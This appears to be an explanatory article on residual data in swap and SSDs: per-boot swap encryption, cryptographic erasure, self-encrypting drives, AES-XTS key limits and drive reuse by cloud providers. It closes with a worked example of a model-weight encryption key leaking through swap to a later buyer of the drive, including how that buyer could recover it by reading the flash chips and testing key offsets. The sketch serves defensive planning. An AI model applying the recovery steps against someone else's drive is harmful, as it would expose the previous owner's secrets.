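Swap is well protected after retirement if it has been encrypted since the machine's first boot with a new random key each boot. The draft urges caution about software encryption because such products typically store their keys on the same drive, where a copy may survive. A per-boot swap key avoids this problem because it is kept in memory. Hibernation images, crash dumps and hypervisor snapshots can still save a copy of the key, so the operator has to rule those out.

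The key disappears when the machine loses power, so there is no erase command to record. The operator can instead document that the machine's configuration has specified random keys since its first boot. US federal agencies must also use encryption modules that have passed a government validation programme, and an ordinary Linux kernel may not have passed it.

Destroying the encryption key does not erase sensitive data that reached the drive before swap was encrypted. The draft rules out cryptographic erasure in this case, unless somebody wiped the drive before encryption was turned on. It also rules out the method when nobody knows whether unencrypted sensitive data was left on the drive. An administrator who inherits a server with encrypted swap and no records is in this position, and should have the drive erase all its storage.

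A self-encrypting drive can meet the conditions for cryptographic erasure even if the operating system never encrypted anything. It encrypts all user data from first use, and the owner can't turn this off. This encryption doesn't protect the data while the machine is running, but destroying the key when the drive is retired makes the data unreadable, including years of swap that the operating system wrote unencrypted.

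The ciphertext stays on the drive after cryptographic erasure, so the encryption has to withstand attack for as long as the data matters. Most self-encrypting drives use AES-XTS. The 2025 revision of the AES-XTS standard recommends encrypting at most 1 TiB with one key and forbids more than 256 TiB, according to slides by Chandramouli and colleagues. Earlier versions set practically no limit. A 30 TB drive with a single key can hold about 27 times the recommended amount, whereas a 16.4 GiB swap area is far below it.

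A per-boot key also helps if the drive fails, because the pages in swap become unreadable when the server loses power, whether or not the drive still responds. An operator can't overwrite a failed drive or send it an erase command, and SNIA advises that destroying it may then be the only safe choice. The draft treats a drive exchanged under warranty as out of the owner's control.

Some servers also have memory modules that keep their contents without power, so anything in memory can remain after shutdown. In *Protecting Secrets of Persistent Systems with Volatility*, Sartakov and Kapitza apply the same remedy as encrypted swap. They mark sensitive programs so that an AMD processor encrypts those programs' memory with a key it generates at each boot and never reveals to software. They also encrypt some of the kernel's memory, because a login on an ordinary Linux system left a readable copy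 of the password there.

### Rented machines

A provider can rent the same drive to many customers in turn without it leaving the building. Each customer reads the drive through its normal connection and can't take it apart, so clearing it between customers is enough to protect the previous one, provided that the provider actually does it. A buyer can take the drive apart, so the provider needs to purge it before selling it.

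Wiping a shared drive is harder because the provider can't erase the whole drive when one customer leaves. The draft guide allows partial wiping, but warns that data may remain in other areas, for example after the drive replaces a bad block. If the drive encrypts each customer's part with its own key, the provider can destroy only the departing customer's key. For cloud storage in general, the draft says cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method, because customers never have access to the physical drive. It advises finding out what a provider offers before storing anything sensitive there.

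Amazon states in its EC2 documentation that it encrypts the fast local drives of its virtual machines with a separate key for each volume, and destroys the keys when the customer stops or terminates the machine. If this works as described, the next customer can't read swap data left on the drive. Practices vary between providers, and there is no common standard yet. IEEE was still developing one for cloud and virtual storage in January 2026, according to Chandramouli and colleagues.

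A customer who rents a whole physical server can often purge the drive with its built-in erase command before returning it. A customer with a virtual machine usually can't, because the virtual disk doesn't pass such commands to the hardware. If the provider has since moved the data, overwriting the virtual disk may not reach the physical drive that originally held it.

A promise to wipe the drive doesn't address the main threat to a confidential VM, because the host operator could have copied the disk long before wiping it. If the guest encrypts its own swap with a per-boot key, the swapped pages are protected whether or not the provider wipes the drive.

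### One page with a key, from eviction to the next owner

Suppose a model server has unencrypted swap on an SSD that doesn't encrypt its contents, and the kernel writes the page that holds the model key to swap.

1. The kernel writes the page to a swap slot. A locked page, encrypted swap or a machine without swap would have prevented the leak here.
2. The server reads the page back, and the kernel frees the slot. The key is still on the drive at an address that root can read. Overwriting the slot would hide the key from root but leave it in the flash.
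3. Weeks later, the kernel puts another page in the slot. The controller writes that page elsewhere, and the old one is now out of the operating system's reach. The controller may erase it the next day or keep it for years.
4. An administrator turns on swap encryption. It has no effect on the old page.
5. The company retires the server and overwrites the drive once. The old page may survive in the spare flash. A working command to erase all blocks would have removed it, and so would melting the drive.
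6. A dealer sells the drive. A buyer who plugs it in sees only zeros, but one who reads the chips may find the page.

The buyer in the last step first has to reassemble the data, because controllers spread it over several chips, and some invert it or alternate bytes between chips. A 1,024 GB dump then has about a trillion possible starting positions for a 32-byte key. A 32-core machine testing a million positions per second on each core would try them all in about nine hours.

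The same drive may also hold the piece of the encrypted model needed for these tests. If the server stored the encrypted file there, parts of it may have survived the same way the key did.

If the developer re-encrypts the model with a new key and deletes every copy of the old file before anyone outside obtains one, the old key left on the drive decrypts nothing. If somebody copied the old file first, the old key still opens that copy, and the developer often can't tell whether this has happened.

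Changing the key after the drive has been sold still protects later versions of the model, which would otherwise be exposed too. The developer can only hope that nobody reads the page before the old version is no longer worth stealing.
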